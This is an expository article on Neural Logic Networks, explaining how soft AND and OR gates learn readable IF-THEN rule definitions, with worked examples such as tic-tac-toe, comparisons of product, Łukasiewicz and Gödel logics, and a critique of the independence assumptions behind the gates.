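# Learning Readable Concept Definitions with Soft AND and OR Gates

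## What the gates are meant to learn: concepts, conditions and rules

Soft AND and OR gates are trainable units in a neural network. Each defines a concept, such as "green ball", using simpler conditions from the layer below. The AND gate learns which of those conditions are necessary for the concept, and the OR gate learns which are sufficient. "Soft" means that inputs, weights and outputs can lie between a plain yes and a plain no while the network trains. After training, a rounding step turns each weight into -1, 0 or 1, and the network can then be read as a list of IF-THEN rules. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method and calls a network of such gates a Neural Logic Network (NLN).

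The method responds to an old complaint about ordinary neural networks. The units in these networks are arranged in layers, and each unit takes its inputs from the previous layer. Every connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it, and a unit becomes active when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. Such networks classify very well, but nobody can read the definition of a class from the weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, already described the trained network as a "black box".

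Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, ball, green and heavy, with weights 3, 2 and 2. With a threshold of 6.5, it responds only to heavy green balls. With a threshold of 3.5, it responds to anything with at least two of the three properties. With a threshold of 2.5, it responds to every ball and to anything that is both green and heavy. The weights are the same in all three cases, so reading the unit means working out which combinations of inputs exceed the threshold. As Towell and Shavlik point out, the work this takes grows with the number of subsets of the inputs, which doubles with every input added. In higher layers, the inputs are themselves the activations of other units. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, trace the problem to these activations, because a value such as 0.37 is hard to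 interpret, unlike True or False.

Readers should be able to interpret each weight in a soft gate without looking at the other weights. In an AND gate, a weight of 1 on "green" means that the object must be green, 0 means that it does not matter whether the object is green, and -1 means that the object must not be green.

### Concepts as sets

Perreault and colleagues build their theory on sets. A concept is a property that an object has or lacks, and they treat it as the set of all objects that have it. Write C₁ for the set of balls, C₂ for the set of green things and C₃ for the set of heavy things. The concept Y, green ball, is the overlap of the first two:

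Y = C₁ ∩ C₂

An object falls under Y if it is a ball AND it is green. Being a ball and being green are both necessary conditions, meaning that each holds for everything that falls under the concept. In terms of sets, Y lies inside both C₁ and C₂ (Y ⊆ C₁ and Y ⊆ C₂). It does not lie inside C₃, because some green balls are light, so heaviness is not part of the definition.

A condition is sufficient for a concept if everything that meets it falls under the concept. The concept "green ball or blue stick" is the union of two sets, so being a blue stick is sufficient for it. The set of blue sticks lies inside the concept, whereas in the earlier example the concept lay inside the set of balls. An OR definition lists sufficient conditions.

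NOT takes the complement of a set, which is everything outside it. The concept "ball that is not green" has two necessary conditions: the object must be a ball, and it must be outside the set of green things.

A learner does not know beforehand which conditions belong in a definition, so Perreault and colleagues rewrite both kinds of definition to include every candidate condition. An object falls under an AND concept if, for each candidate, either the candidate is not necessary or the object meets it. A green ball that is not heavy still counts as a "green ball" because heaviness is not necessary. An object falls under an OR concept if at least one candidate is both sufficient and present. The rewritten definitions are logically equivalent to the originals, but they split the search for a definition into one question per candidate (is this condition necessary, sufficient or neither?), and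 the gate has one weight for each question.

But inclusion alone does not determine a single definition. Every green ball is round, so roundness is also a necessary condition, and "round green ball" picks out exactly the same objects as "green ball". Learning the shorter definition therefore requires an additional criterion that favours it.

### From an OR of ANDs to a set of rules

A single gate can express only simple concepts. For example, no single AND or OR of the conditions "green" and "ball", with or without NOT, picks out the things that are green or balls but not both. Two layers of gates are enough to express this concept, as "green and not a ball" OR "a ball and not green". Logicians call an OR of ANDs a disjunctive normal form (DNF), and every Boolean concept, meaning one that depends only on a finite list of yes-or-no conditions, can be written this way.

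*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the proof as a recipe. The first step is to list every combination of the conditions in a truth table and mark the rows where the concept applies. Each marked row then gets an AND that is true only in that row, with NOT applied to the absent conditions. Joining these ANDs with OR gives a formula that is true in the marked rows and false in all others. Dehghani cautions that the number of ANDs can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, and that proving a formula exists does not provide a way to find it from examples.

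A DNF is also easy to read. Each AND inside it is a rule of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN the example belongs to this class." Because the rules are joined by OR, an example belongs to the class if at least one rule fires and lies outside it if none do. If the definition didn't exclude examples on which no rule fires, the rules would give only sufficient conditions for the class, and other examples might also belong to it.

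The NLN copies this structure, with a layer of AND gates followed by a layer of OR gates. Only the AND gates may use negated conditions. Perreault and colleagues forbid negation in the OR layer to keep the rules readable. "Green and a ball" is logically the same as "not (not green or not a ball)", so if both layers allowed negation, one could rewrite an AND gate as an OR gate, and it would no longer have a fixed reading as a rule.

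Their clearest example is tic-tac-toe. The data consist of 958 finished boards, and the class to define is "X has won". Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and let x₁ stand for "there is an X on square 1". The definition is then

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₄ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₈ ∧ x₉) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₇) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₈) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₉) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₉) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₇)

where ∧ stands for AND and ∨ for OR. There are eight rules of three squares each, for the three rows, the three columns and the two diagonals. The first one reads: IF squares 1, 2 and 3 all hold an X, THEN X has won. The truth-table recipe would also produce a correct definition, but with a separate AND for every winning board and all nine squares spelled out in each. That is closer to a list of past games than to a statement of what winning is. The NLN recovered the eight short rules exactly.

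In a network with two layers, "necessary" describes a condition's relation to a rule, and "sufficient" describes the rule's relation to the class. In the example, an X in the centre is neither necessary nor sufficient for a win, but it is necessary for completing the diagonal from square 1 to square 9, and completing that diagonal is sufficient for a win. So a condition with a weight of 1 in an AND gate is necessary for that gate's rule, but may well not be necessary for the class.

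Every Boolean concept can be written as a DNF, an OR of ANDs, but some DNFs are too long for a person to read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, give the example of a concept that requires at least one condition from each of n pairs. Written as an AND of ORs, the definition mentions 2n conditions. As an OR of ANDs, it needs a separate AND for every way of choosing one condition from each pair, which comes to n·2ⁿ mentions. With ten pairs, the first form has 20 mentions and the second has 10,240.

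### Finding the rules from examples

Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can hold an X, an O or nothing, which gives 27 conditions. An AND can include each condition as it is, include its negation or leave it out, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, ways to write a single rule, which is too many to try them all.

Neural networks avoid such searches by using gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller value would reduce the error on the training examples. It then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and repeats the process many times. This requires that a small change in a weight make a small change in the output. An ordinary AND doesn't meet that requirement, because a condition is either in it or out of it. Soft gates let a condition be partly included during training, and rounding at the end makes each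 condition fully in or out.

Rules that fit the training examples may still fail on new ones, so researchers check them with cross-validation. Perreault and colleagues use the five-fold version, in which they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The score is the average of the five results.

The score is usually the F1 score. A plain count of correct answers is misleading when one class is rare, because a classifier that never predicts the rare class is still right most of the time. F1 combines precision, the share of examples assigned to the class that belong to it, with recall, the share of the class's members that the classifier finds. If a set of rules assigns 10 examples to the class, 8 of them correctly, and the class has 16 members, then precision is 80 per cent and recall is 50 per cent. F1 is their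 harmonic mean, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so good precision cannot make up for very poor recall.

### Where the gates come from

Artificial neurons have been linked to logic since they were first proposed. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) noted that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so they treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. They drew small nets for OR, AND and "this and not that", and showed how to build larger logical expressions from them. In the simplest version, a cell with two inputs computes AND if both must be active to fire it, and OR if one is enough. But the nets had a fixed structure and could not learn a definition, so whoever built one had to know the definition already.

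Pedrycz introduced trainable AND and OR units in 1993, drawing on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *OR/AND Neuron in Modeling Fuzzy Set Connectives* (Hirota and Pedrycz, 1994) combined both types into one three-layer unit. A survey by Pedrycz (1994), in *Neural Networks*, already contains much of the later design: a hidden layer of AND neurons, an output OR neuron, negated inputs, and training by gradient descent. Pedrycz's AND neuron joins each input to its weight by OR and then takes the AND of the results. A weight of 1 makes the joined value 1 whatever the input, so the input has no effect, while a weight of 0 passes the input through unchanged. This is the reverse of the convention in the NLN, where 1 means "included" and 0 means "left out".

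Another approach kept ordinary neurons but started from logical rules. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) translated rules written by experts into the weights and thresholds of a network and let training correct them, with good results on two problems from molecular biology. Towell and Shavlik (1993) also extracted rules from trained networks that come close to the networks' accuracy, so Perreault and colleagues go too far in saying that the knowledge could not be extracted after training. The extracted rules have the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold", for example at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E. Extracting them takes a separate procedure, which groups similar weights, averages them and discards the groups that seem not to matter, and Towell and Shavlik accept that the rules may differ from the network in places. Soft gates should make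 most of that work unnecessary, because the trained units already have the form of rules.

Payani and Fekri began this line of work and named the networks in *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (2019). They gave every input a "membership weight" between 0 and 1, where 1 includes the input and 0 leaves it out in both kinds of gate, and stacked an AND layer and an OR layer to form a DNF. Wang and colleagues adopted these gates in their 2019 paper for classifying tables of data. They introduced their next system, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) and developed it further in their 2023 paper. The RRL ends in a linear layer, which gives every rule a positive or negative weight for each class and adds up the weights of the rules that fire. This makes it more flexible than a DNF, but a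 single rule no longer decides the class.

Perreault and colleagues posted their version in August 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They extended the weights down to -1 so that one weight can represent either a condition or its absence, whereas the earlier gates needed a second, negated copy of every input. They also gave each gate a bias, which here is a probability that stands for relevant conditions the data do not record. They derived the gates from a probabilistic model, while their predecessors had chosen formulas that behaved as desired.

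Two other methods have similar names. Teh used "neural logic network" in 1995 for networks whose values represent true, false or unknown, with two sets of weights per neuron. The "Logical Neural Networks" that Riegel and others at IBM introduced in 2020 start from a template for a rule about relations between things and search for the best rule of that form in a relational database. An NLN works on a table of features and needs no template.

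## How a soft AND gate and a soft OR gate compute

A soft gate takes one number between 0 and 1 for each candidate condition and returns one number between 0 and 1 for the concept it defines. An input of 1 means the object certainly meets the condition, and 0 means it certainly does not. Perreault and colleagues treat values in between as probabilities, so an input of 0.9 for "ball" means the object is a ball with probability 0.9.

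Yes-or-no features enter the network as 0 or 1. The NLN converts a measurement, such as an object's mass in kilograms, to a value between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a boundary and a sharpness. With the boundary at 10 kilograms and a sharpness of 0.5, an object of 10 kilograms gets 0.5 for "heavy", one of 11.7 kilograms gets 0.70 and one of 20 kilograms gets 0.99. A greater sharpness makes the curve steeper, so fewer objects get values near 0.5.

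### The AND gate

The formula for the AND gate follows from the rewritten definition of an AND concept, in which every candidate condition is either not necessary or present. A candidate can violate this in only one way, by being necessary and absent. Write Aⱼ for the gate's weight on condition j, which is the probability that the condition is necessary, and cⱼ for the probability that the object meets it. The object lacks the condition with probability 1 − cⱼ. If necessity and presence are independent, the candidate violates the definition with probability Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ) and passes with probability

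1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ)

Adding the probabilities of the ways a candidate can pass gives the same result as the formula. Suppose "ball" has a weight of 0.8 and an input of 0.9. With probability 0.2, the condition is not necessary and the candidate passes whatever the object is. With probability 0.8, the condition is necessary and the candidate passes only if the object is a ball, which has probability 0.9. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, which equals the formula's 1 − 0.8 × 0.1.

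The concept is present only if all the candidates pass, so the gate multiplies their factors together, which again treats them as independent:

output = ∏ⱼ (1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ))

The symbol ∏ⱼ means "multiply over all conditions j". With a weight of 1, the factor is cⱼ, so if the object lacks that condition, the whole product is 0. With a weight of 0, the factor is 1 and the condition has no effect. Wang and colleagues borrow two terms from electronics, using "open circuit" for an included condition that settles the result on its own and "short circuit" for a condition that a weight of 0 removes from the calculation. Weights between 0 and 1 soften the penalty for a missing condition. At 0.8, the factor for a missing condition is 0.2, which greatly lowers the output but doesn't make it 0.

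Payani and Fekri derived the same factor from a truth table. They listed the four combinations of a yes-or-no input and a yes-or-no weight, required the factor to be 0 only when the condition is included but absent, and wrote an expression that fits.

A negative weight concerns the absence of a condition. If the weight on "green" is -0.65, then with probability 0.65 the object must not be green. The candidate now fails when the object is green, so its factor is 1 − |Aⱼ|cⱼ. The complete AND gate is

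output = a × ∏ⱼ fⱼ

where fⱼ = 1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ) if Aⱼ is positive or zero, and fⱼ = 1 − |Aⱼ|cⱼ if Aⱼ is negative. The number a in front is the bias, which stands for necessary conditions that the data do not record. If nothing is missing, a = 1.

Perreault and colleagues give an example of a trained gate with weights of 0.80, -0.65 and 0.15 on "ball", "green" and "heavy". Take an object with inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for these three conditions, and let a = 1.

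| Condition | Input | Trained weight | Factor | Rounded weight | Factor after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.92 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Green | 0.2 | -0.65 | 1 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.87 | -1 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.955 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | | | 0.764 | | 0.72 |

After rounding, the gate defines "ball that is not green". The trained and rounded gates give similar outputs for this object because its inputs are uncertain, but they differ more for clear cases. A light ball that is certainly not green gets 0.85 from the trained gate, because the small weight on "heavy" lowers the output, and 1 from the rounded gate. A light green ball gets 0.35 × 0.85, or about 0.30, from the trained gate and 0 from the rounded one. So the trained gate's output reflects uncertainty about the definition even when the object's properties are certain. That uncertainty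 also makes the definition awkward to put into words. Perreault and colleagues try describing it as a concept that is likely a type of ball, probably not green, and possibly but improbably heavy.

### The OR gate

For an OR concept, one candidate that is both sufficient and present is enough. The weight Oⱼ is the probability that condition j is sufficient, so candidate j establishes the concept with probability Oⱼcⱼ. Several candidates may do so at once, and simply adding their probabilities could give more than 1. It is easier to work out the probability that none of them does, which is the product of the terms 1 − Oⱼcⱼ, and subtract it from 1:

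output = 1 − (1 − o) × ∏ⱼ (1 − Oⱼcⱼ)

A negative weight means that the absence of the condition is sufficient, and the term becomes 1 − |Oⱼ|(1 − cⱼ). The bias o represents sufficient conditions not recorded in the data and is 0 if there are none. Statisticians have long used the version with positive weights, which they call "noisy-OR".

Suppose an OR gate for "green ball or blue stick" has weights of 0.9 on "green ball", 0.05 on "yellow cup" and 0.8 on "blue stick", and the layer below gives these concepts values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. With o = 0, the output is 1 − 0.37 × 0.995 × 0.68 = 0.75. Rounding the weights to 1, 0 and 1 raises it to 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. Both results are higher than the largest input because each additional candidate can raise an OR gate's output but never lower it. The reverse is true of additional conditions in an AND gate.

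Feeding a layer of AND gates into an OR gate gives the soft version of a DNF. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026), which introduces a single model that induces rules across problems without retraining, scores its rules with the same arithmetic. It multiplies the truth values of the conditions in each rule to get Cₖ, then combines the rules as 1 − ∏ₖ(1 − Cₖ). If three rules each score 0.6, the class scores 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. That score is reasonable if the rules are separate pieces of evidence, but too high if they are near-copies of one another.

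### One weight for a condition and its negation

Perreault and colleagues define the weight of an AND gate as the probability that the condition is necessary minus the probability that its absence is necessary. Different pairs of probabilities can give the same weight, since 0.6 − 0.2 and 0.4 − 0 both equal 0.4. Perreault and colleagues therefore assume that at least one of the two probabilities is always zero. A weight of 0.4 then means a probability of 0.4 for "must be green", 0 for "must not be green", and 0.6 for "colour doesn't matter".

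The earlier gates instead add a negated copy, 1 − x, of every input x. Payani and Fekri (2019) noted in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* that this doubles the number of parameters. For the 27 conditions of tic-tac-toe, such an AND gate needs 54 weights, while a signed gate needs 27.

For each measurement, the RRL of Wang and colleagues creates a set of lower bounds, such as "heavier than 10 kilograms", and a separate set of upper bounds, such as "lighter than 15 kilograms". It draws the bounds at random and keeps them fixed, so training can only choose among them. The NLN again needs only one kind, because a negative weight on "heavier than 15 kilograms" already means "lighter than 15 kilograms". It also adjusts the bounds during training.

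A signed weight cannot give "must be green" and "must not be green" a probability of 0.5 each, as two separate weights can. Its sign selects one of the two conditions, and to switch to the other it must pass through 0, where colour has no effect on the gate. Perreault and colleagues call this a "cognitive bias" in the model.

The restriction takes little away from the finished rules. If the weights for "green" and "not green" are both 0.5, the two factors multiply to 0.5 whether or not the object is green, so the AND gate's output is halved regardless of colour. If both weights are 1, the gate never fires, because no object is both green and not green. In an OR gate, setting both weights to 1 would make the concept true of everything. No useful definition contains either combination, so any harm from the restriction must come during training, if a weight that starts on the wrong side fails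 to cross over.

### Conditions that the data do not record

Suppose a data set records the shape of objects but not their colour, and 30 per cent of the balls are green. No gate can then separate the green balls from the others. The best definition of "green ball" has a weight of 1 on "ball" and a bias of a = 0.3. The gate returns 0.3 for every ball and 0 for everything else.

In general, a is the probability that the object meets all the unrecorded necessary conditions, given that it meets the recorded ones. Because a refers only to objects that already meet the recorded conditions, the gate can multiply by it without assuming that the recorded and unrecorded conditions are independent. Perreault and colleagues point out that a direct translation into fuzzy logic would have required that assumption. It may not hold if, for example, colour depends on shape, so that the share of green things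 among balls differs from their share among sticks.

But each gate has only one value of a. If half of the small balls are green but only a tenth of the large ones are, a = 0.3 is correct on average but wrong for both sizes. A network can represent the difference with two AND gates, one for small balls with a = 0.5 and one for large balls with a = 0.1, but this makes the set of rules longer.

The bias o of an OR gate is the probability that the concept is present when none of its recorded sufficient conditions is met. If the gate lists possible causes of an event, o accounts for causes missing from the list. Perreault and colleagues give the example of a dropped bucket of water.

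The parameter a sets a ceiling on the output of an AND gate, and o sets a floor under the output of an OR gate. An AND gate with a = 0 is never active and an OR gate with o = 1 is always active, so either gate is useless at that setting. In a finished NLN, suppose a class has o = 0.05 and one rule with a = 0.8 fires on an object. The output for the class is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81. If a second rule with a = 0.6 also fires, the output rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.92. If no rule fires, it is 0.05.

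In an ordinary neural network, the bias shifts a unit's threshold and so helps determine which combinations of inputs activate it. In a soft gate, changing the bias a from 1 to 0.3 leaves the list of necessary conditions unchanged and only lowers the confidence with which meeting them implies the concept. A reader can therefore get the definition from the weights before looking at the bias. Payani and Fekri's gates and those of the RRL have no bias, which is equivalent to fixing a at 1 and o at 0. On data with missing causes, they have to account for the exceptions in some other way.

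### Turning an AND gate into an OR gate

De Morgan's laws connect AND and OR through negation. For example, "not both a ball and green" means the same as "not a ball, or not green". Perreault and colleagues prove that their gates obey these laws exactly, for intermediate values as well as for 0 and 1.

The proof is short. The opposite of an AND gate has the output

1 − a × ∏ⱼ fⱼ

If an OR gate has bias o = 1 − a and the sign of every weight is flipped, so that Oⱼ = −Aⱼ, its formula matches the AND gate's factor by factor. The factor 1 − o equals a. Where the AND gate has a positive weight, the OR gate has a negative one, and its factor 1 − |Oⱼ|(1 − cⱼ) equals 1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ). The factors for negative weights in the AND gate match in the same way.

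Converting the gate in the table gives an OR gate with weights of -0.80, 0.65 and -0.15 and a bias of 0. On the same object, it returns 1 − 0.764 = 0.236. It defines "not a ball, or green", with a small contribution from "not heavy". Swapping one gate for the other inside a network also requires flipping the signs of the outgoing weights, because the next layer receives the opposite concept.

So in a network with negation in every layer, the reader has some choice in whether to call a gate AND or OR. Perreault and colleagues see some use in this for deep networks, where an expert could decide after training which reading of a gate makes more sense. It is a nuisance for a set of rules, so they keep negation out of the OR layer.

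### Laws that fail for values between 0 and 1

Other laws of logic do not hold. In ordinary logic, repeating a condition changes nothing, so "a ball and a ball" means the same as "a ball". Product gates lack this property, which is called idempotence. If "ball" has the value 0.9, then "ball and ball" has the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ten copies of "ball" joined by AND have a value of only 0.35. Repetition with OR raises the value instead, so "ball or ball" has the value 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

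Data sets often contain two features that record nearly the same thing, so a definition can repeat a condition by accident. For example, "round green ball" and "green ball" pick out the same objects, but a soft AND gate gives the first a lower value whenever "round" is below 1. Repeating a condition is certain to leave the output unchanged only when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

Distributivity fails too. In ordinary logic, "a ball, and either green or heavy" is the same concept as "a green ball or a heavy ball". With all three conditions at 0.5, the first wording gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the second gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44. The outputs differ because "ball" occurs twice in the second wording, and the formula treats the occurrences as separate events. Two logically equivalent definitions can therefore have different outputs, and so different training errors, until the weights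 and inputs are all 0 or 1.

Long products cause more trouble in practice. An AND gate may learn the right conditions but also keep a weight of 0.05 on each of fifty irrelevant ones. If an object meets all the right conditions but none of the irrelevant ones, each stray weight multiplies the output by 0.95, so the gate outputs 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, when it should output 1. In an OR gate, fifty stray weights of 0.05 on conditions that are present raise the output to 0.92 when it should be 0.

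The AND gates are more vulnerable to this because most of the conditions in a typical table are absent. On a finished tic-tac-toe board, only 9 of the 27 conditions hold, one for each square. Suppose an AND gate has a weight of 1 on each of the three conditions for X filling the top row, and 0.05 on the other 24. On a board where X has filled that row, 18 of those 24 are absent, so the output is 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.40. This puts the probability that the concept is present below one half, even though the three large weights encode the right rule. Rounding the stray weights to 0 restores the output to 1. Until then, the same multiplication also shrinks the gradients used in training.

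### What changes under another fuzzy logic

These peculiarities come from multiplication, which is only one way to extend AND to values between 0 and 1. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) list the requirements for such an extension in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The order and grouping of the inputs must not matter, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining any value with 1 must leave it unchanged. Multiplication meets these requirements and gives product logic. Łukasiewicz logic and Gödel logic are two other well-known choices. Łukasiewicz logic adds the inputs and cuts off the result at 0 or 1, while Gödel logic takes the smallest input for AND and the largest for OR. In all three, NOT x is 1 − x, and OR follows from AND by De Morgan's laws.

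A gate in one of these logics uses that logic's OR and NOT to express "not necessary, or present" for each candidate, then joins the results with its AND. The table shows the results for the gate from the earlier example and for a gate whose own conditions are all met but that also has fifty stray weights of 0.05 on absent conditions.

| | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | xy | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(x, y) |
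| x OR y | x + y − xy | min(1, x + y) | max(x, y) |
| Not necessary (weight A), or present (input c) | 1 − A + Ac | min(1, 1 − A + c) | max(1 − A, c) |
| 0.9 AND 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Example gate, trained weights | 0.764 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Example gate, rounded weights | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fifty stray weights | 0.08 | 0 | 0.95 |

The Łukasiewicz gate returns 1 for the example because each weight sets a minimum value for its condition. The weight on "ball" is 0.8 and the object has 0.9, so there is no penalty. This gate is just as strict about repetition as the product gate, and stricter when several conditions fall short. Leandro (2026) points out in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* that two values of 0.5 combine to 0 under this AND, whereas multiplication gives 0.25. Twenty stray weights of 0.05 on absent conditions are enough to reduce the output to 0.

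Gödel logic is idempotent, and the stray weights barely affect it, but it has a weakness in learning. As *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains, only the smallest input of a Gödel AND receives any gradient, so each example can correct only one condition of a rule at a time.

Some Łukasiewicz gates apply the weights differently, by multiplying first and then adding. For an OR with two inputs, *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) proposes min(1, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and s₁ and s₂ the inputs. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), the IBM paper on learning from rule templates, has a matching AND. It starts from a bias, normally 1, and subtracts each input's shortfall times its weight. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.08 − 0.13 − 0.045 = 0.745, close to the product gate's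 0.764. The two stay close as long as the total shortfall is small. With fifty stray weights, the subtractions add up to 2.5, and the output is again 0.

A gate of this kind is an ordinary neuron with its output cut off at 0 and 1, so it takes little computation. Leandro's neurons have weights of -1, 0 or 1 after training, and the bias decides whether a neuron is an AND or an OR. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 on "ball" and -1 on "green", with inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. With a bias of 0, it computes "ball and not green" and returns 0.7. With a bias of 1, it computes "ball or not green", and the sum of 1.7 is cut off at 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so a reader has to check the bias to tell which gate it is, whereas a product gate's type is part of its formula.

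Perreault and colleagues accept that their gates would still be trainable in Łukasiewicz logic and would keep their logical meaning, but the outputs could no longer be read as probabilities. If an object is a ball with probability 0.9 and not green with probability 0.8, the probability that it is both depends on how the two are related. It can be as low as 0.7, the Łukasiewicz result, or as high as 0.8, the Gödel result. Multiplication gives 0.72, which is correct if the two are independent.

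All three logics agree with ordinary AND and OR when every input is 0 or 1, every weight is -1, 0 or 1, and no bias affects the result, so the choice of logic then makes no difference to the finished rules. The choice does matter during training, and afterwards for measurements near a boundary. Van Krieken and colleagues studied it in a different setting, where people supply the logical formulas and a network is trained to satisfy them. They found that the combinations of operators that improved learning most did not obey the usual logical laws. Product gates keep De Morgan's laws and a link to probability, but they are sensitive to repeated conditions and stray weights until rounding removes them.

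## Whether the outputs and weights are really probabilities

A soft gate multiplies probabilities, which gives the right answer only when the events are independent. Perreault and colleagues need three independence assumptions to derive their formulas. They defend two as modelling choices and call the other an approximation.

The formulas also combine two kinds of probability. The share of balls that are green is a frequency, which anyone could measure by counting. The probability that a green ball has to be heavy is a degree of belief, because heaviness either is part of the definition or isn't, and the learner is uncertain which. In the theory, the biases and inputs are frequencies and the weights are beliefs. An output of 0.7 can therefore mean that 70 per cent of such objects fall under the concept, or that the learner is 70 per cent sure that all of them do.

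### Three assumptions of independence

The theory assumes that knowing whether an object meets a condition gives no information about the role of any condition in the next layer. For example, finding a heavy object does not make it more likely that green balls have to be heavy. But the two are linked once the learner also knows whether the object falls under the concept. If a light object is a green ball, green balls don't have to be heavy. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that they assume independence only while the label is unknown. Their answer covers prediction but not training, where every example comes with its label.

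The roles of different conditions must also be independent of one another, which is not how people think. Someone who knows that a concept requires "green" will not expect it to require "red" too, and someone who knows that it requires "green" and "ball" will think it more likely to require a tennis racket. Perreault and colleagues reply that the assumption suits a learner with no understanding of the conditions. They compare such a learner to the operator in John Searle's "Chinese room", who handles Chinese symbols by rule without knowing what they mean. They call this attitude "total open-mindedness", since every combination of conditions starts out equally likely.

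Even an open-minded learner loses this independence after a few examples. The paper does not discuss this problem. Suppose the only candidates are "green" and "heavy", each necessary with probability 0.5, and the learner sees a light, red object that lies outside the concept. At least one of the two conditions must then be necessary. Three of the four combinations remain, so each condition is necessary with probability 2/3, and the probability that both are necessary is 1/3. Two separate weights of 2/3 would make that probability 4/9, because a gate with one weight per condition cannot record that at least one of them is necessary.

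The remaining assumption is that concepts in the same layer are independent once the recorded features are known. Perreault and colleagues call it the least realistic of the three and concede that it is usually false. It holds for the input layer, but in later layers it holds only if no two concepts share a condition from the layer below, which becomes less likely as networks get deeper.

### Two concepts that share a hidden condition

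For example, the network might be given a heavy, bouncy ball of unrecorded colour, where half of such balls are green. One layer contains the concepts "heavy green ball" and "bouncy green ball". The ball fits both if it is green and neither if it isn't. The next layer combines the two concepts.

| | If green | If not green | True probability | Gate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy green ball | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
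| Bouncy green ball | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| At least one (OR) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The gates multiply values as if the colour for each concept were drawn independently. This can also make the OR gate's output too low. Suppose every ball is either green or red, with both equally likely, and one concept requires green while the other requires red. Exactly one concept is then always present, so the true value of the OR is 1, but the gate returns 0.75.

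The OR gate in the two-layer NLN combines rules as if they were independent. Suppose two rules for a class each have a bias of 0.4 because of the same missing colour. When both fire, the gate returns 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, although the true probability is 0.4. A classifier with a threshold of one half would then predict the class and be wrong in 60% of these cases.

Perreault and colleagues answer that the exact calculation takes too much computation. It goes through every yes-or-no combination of the concepts in one layer, works out the next layer for each combination, and averages the results. For neighbouring layers of m and n concepts, this requires a table with 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ entries, which the program must recompute after every training step. Two layers of ten concepts need about a million entries. The networks in their experiments have 128 rules, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations.

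They also ran a small test of how much the shortcut affects accuracy. They generated random networks of ten AND layers with 2 to 6 concepts per layer, using 30 networks for each width and 1,000 data points for each network. On average, half of the weights were 0, and the rest were split evenly between 1 and -1. The squared error was the same for both calculations in the first layer and differed slightly in deeper layers. They describe the difference as negligible but call the test preliminary.

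Squared error increases only slightly when a predicted probability is moderately wrong. If an event has probability 0.5, predicting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, and predicting 0.75 gives 0.3125. A prediction that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025. So the test can miss probabilities that are noticeably wrong.

The test also drew the hidden conditions of each gate independently, so no two gates in a layer depended directly on the same missing fact. But shared missing facts are the most important case for the two-layer NLN, where missing facts enter through the biases of the rules. Even the exact calculation would fail in this case, because it still treats the biases of different rules as independent. Two rules "heavy ball" and "bouncy ball", each with a bias of 0.5 because of the missing colour, would together get 0.75 with either calculation.

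A better reply is that the assumptions often do not matter. When the inputs and weights are whole numbers and the biases have no effect, the gates are ordinary AND and OR gates, which do not assume independence. This is true of the finished rules for tic-tac-toe. Other finished networks have whole-number weights but may keep biases between 0 and 1, and a measurement near a boundary still gives an intermediate input. If two rules share the condition "heavy" and the object gets 0.5 for it, the OR gate makes the same error as with the missing colour.

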